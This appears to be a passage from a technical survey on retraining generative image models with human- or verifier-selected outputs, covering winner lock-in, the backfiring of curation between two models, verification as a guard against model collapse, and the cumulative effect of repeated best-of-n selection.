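Without reference data, the loop can end at any single image $x_i$, where a model that produces only $x_i$ and users who want only $x_i$ sustain each other. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to such a state if it starts close enough, and call this "winner lock-in". The winner must already make up more than three quarters of the output, and users must already strongly prefer it, so the theorem does not show that a slight early lead decides the outcome.

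With enough reference data, the loop instead has a single end point, which it reaches from any start. The proof requires

$$s\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

where $s$ is again the share of selected images and $\tau$ sets how sharply users distinguish between images. The experiments used $\tau=5$. At that value the theorem covers only training sets in which fewer than one image in ten billion is a selected one. The team does say that its constants are worst cases, and the experiments were stable far outside this range.

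In these experiments, a CIFAR-10 model went through 20 training rounds, with 5,000 of 10,000 images selected in each. When users initially wanted airplanes, the airplane share rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cats became dominant instead if users initially wanted cats. With 90% real images in each training set, all ten classes stayed close to equal, whichever of the two users initially wanted.

Changing tastes may have contributed little to this. With $\beta=0.01$, the original taste vector kept 82% of its weight after 20 rounds, so users wanted nearly the same thing throughout. Varying $\beta$ changed how fast tastes moved but did not affect the lock-in. A fixed preference for airplanes would probably have produced much the same takeover.

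The team also asked which reference images to add. The goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% of the output. Invented costs made images of these four classes expensive to collect. The users initially wanted airplanes.

| Reference data | Share of the training set | Lowest share among the four classes after 20 rounds | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| all classes equally | 50% | 5.9% | 41,000 |
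| all classes equally | 80% | 9.7% | 65,600 |
| chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 8.4% | 44,043 |

A smaller set of well-chosen reference data met the goal where a larger, evenly mixed set failed. But the developer has to know beforehand which classes need protection.

### Two models that train on each other's images

Web data mixes the outputs of many generators. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs, with people selecting some of the generated data. They assume that each training loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that both the losses and the models respond smoothly to changes. Neural networks do not have such losses. Under these assumptions, the pair converges to a single stable state if every round includes enough real data.

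The main theorem gives the effect on a model's final reward $J$ of adding a little more selected data:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \lambda}=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\;S\,g\big\rangle$$

$\lambda$ is the share of selected data, $g$ is the direction in which that data pushes the model's weights, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that would raise the reward fastest. The matrix $S$ describes how the push changes as it passes through the other model and back. In a suitable single-model loop, selected data that pushes the weights toward higher reward raises the reward, but with two models $S$ can reverse the push.

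Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a text model and an image model, each reduced to two numbers, $\theta$ and $\phi$. The text model's reward is the first number in $\theta$. In the stable state,

$$\theta=\phi+\lambda\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \phi=\frac17\begin{pmatrix}-9&6\\6&3\end{pmatrix}\theta$$

The selected data pushes the first number up by $\lambda$, but solving the two equations gives $\theta=\lambda(-0.5,-2.5)$, so the reward falls.

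The example is flawed because its matrix has an eigenvalue of about −1.64. Small deviations therefore grow with every exchange, and repeated training would move away from this stable state instead of towards it. The conclusion still holds if the matrix has the rows (0.13, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.77). The loop then converges, and the text model's reward falls by 0.92 for each unit of $\lambda$.

The team also trained two CIFAR-10 generators, one to favour warm colours and the other to favour cool ones. Each training set was half real images and half selected ones. The researchers then gave the warm model another 2,000 selected images per round. The extra images raised its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. They lowered the reward when the share was larger, because many of them then came from the cool model.

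Some images in these runs became almost monochrome. Zhang and colleagues call the experiments "stress tests and existence proofs", which seems right. The experiments show that more selection can backfire, but not how often this would happen between real generators, whose users mostly agree on what a good picture is.

### When selection prevents collapse

Repeated training on generated data can also fail without selection. Each model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's outputs, so it misses rare images and adds errors, and both problems carry over to the next model. Researchers call this decline model collapse. Ferbach and colleagues exclude it by assuming that each model fits its training distribution perfectly, so their theorems cannot show whether selection would prevent it.

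Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give an exact condition for a simple classifier with two possible labels. A generator labels the training examples and is wrong with probability $p$. A verifier then keeps correct examples with probability $\phi$ and incorrect ones with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, the classifier trained on what remains is perfect if

$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

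and wrong every time if $p$ is above this limit. The condition amounts to saying that more than half of the kept labels are correct. A verifier that keeps correct examples five times as often as incorrect ones can rescue a generator that is wrong up to 83% of the time.

This result is too optimistic for images. A classifier has to give one answer, so it can follow the majority of its training labels, but an image generator learns to reproduce the proportions in its training data. If 40% of the kept teapot pictures have the wrong number of lemons, a generator that fits them perfectly will get the number wrong 40% of the time. The verifier still helps, but accuracy no longer jumps suddenly to perfect.

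Another of the team's findings probably transfers better. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates the particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones. In a test on news summaries, the language model Llama-3 was worse at selecting from Llama-2's outputs than Llama-2 itself, although Llama-3 is the stronger model.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds of training on data filtered by a verifier. It uses linear regression, where the task is to estimate a set of coefficients $\theta^*$ from noisy data. The verifier has its own value for the coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated data point only if the point is roughly consistent with $\theta_c$. In a single round, filtering makes the estimate less random but pulls it towards $\theta_c$. The estimate improves if the verifier's bias is small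 enough and it accepts enough data points.

Over many rounds the pull wins. For a suitable training schedule, Yi and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{sampling noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

and the noise term vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The estimate ends at the verifier's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. A stricter verifier only gets it there sooner. With a slightly biased verifier, the early rounds bring real gains, which later stall or reverse. A developer who stopped after two or three rounds would see only the gains.

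The team tested this on images by training a small generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and each round kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the best FID was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Quality collapsed without the filter, and with weaker verifiers it plateaued early or declined.

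The best verifier had trained on the 60,000 real digits, so the loop gave the generator information it had never seen. A reward model trained on people's judgements can do the same. The team also selected images separately for each digit, because otherwise the digits that were easiest to draw would have dominated the training set.

### Few rounds, changing scorers and new data

A typical filter always keeps the highest-scoring candidate, while the choosers in these theorems sometimes pick a worse one. Repeated strict selection has a simple formula too. If a model fits perfectly, one round of best-of-4 turns the score percentile $F$ into $F^4$, and another turns that into $F^{16}$. After $t$ rounds the result equals a single round of

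$$\text{best-of-}4^{\,t}$$

Three rounds amount to best-of-64, and ten to best-of-1,048,576. Developers have reported nothing close to this. In the Stable Diffusion 2 experiments by Anil's team, one real round seems to have moved the model only a fraction as far as an ideal round would.

Real training loops are also short. *DreamSync*, for example, ran three rounds. After three rounds, the two-group bias of 0.2 points gives the favored group a 65% share, which is a noticeable skew but far from total dominance.

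The idealised loops, however, leave out a failure that developers may meet first. In the theorems, the reward never falls, and retraining changes only how often each image appears. The collapses that Xu's and Zheng's teams saw suggest that imperfect learning can ruin a model long before its outputs concentrate on those with the highest scores.

Developers often change scorers between rounds as well. With many candidates and a perfect fit, the exponents add up:

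$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\,r_1(x)+r_2(x)+\cdots+r_t(x)}$$

Suppose that ten rounds use ten scorers, each with its own independent bias of typical size 0.2 between the two groups. The biases partly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.63, which gives odds of 1.9 to 1 instead of the 7.4 to 1 that ten identical biases would give. Changing scorers therefore protects against errors peculiar to the old one, but alternating between scorers that disagree involves trade-offs. For loops with two curators, *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that no procedure of this kind can simultaneously keep all the content on which they disagree, give both equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the starting model.

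New data works like reference data. Most of the supervised stages that developers describe include real images or images that people selected. Starting the next generator from a new pretraining run also dilutes whatever the previous generator had accumulated, though less so if the new web data already contains images that people picked from earlier generators. Biases that most scorers share, such as the preference for attractive faces, keep adding up in the exponent even when the developer switches scorers.
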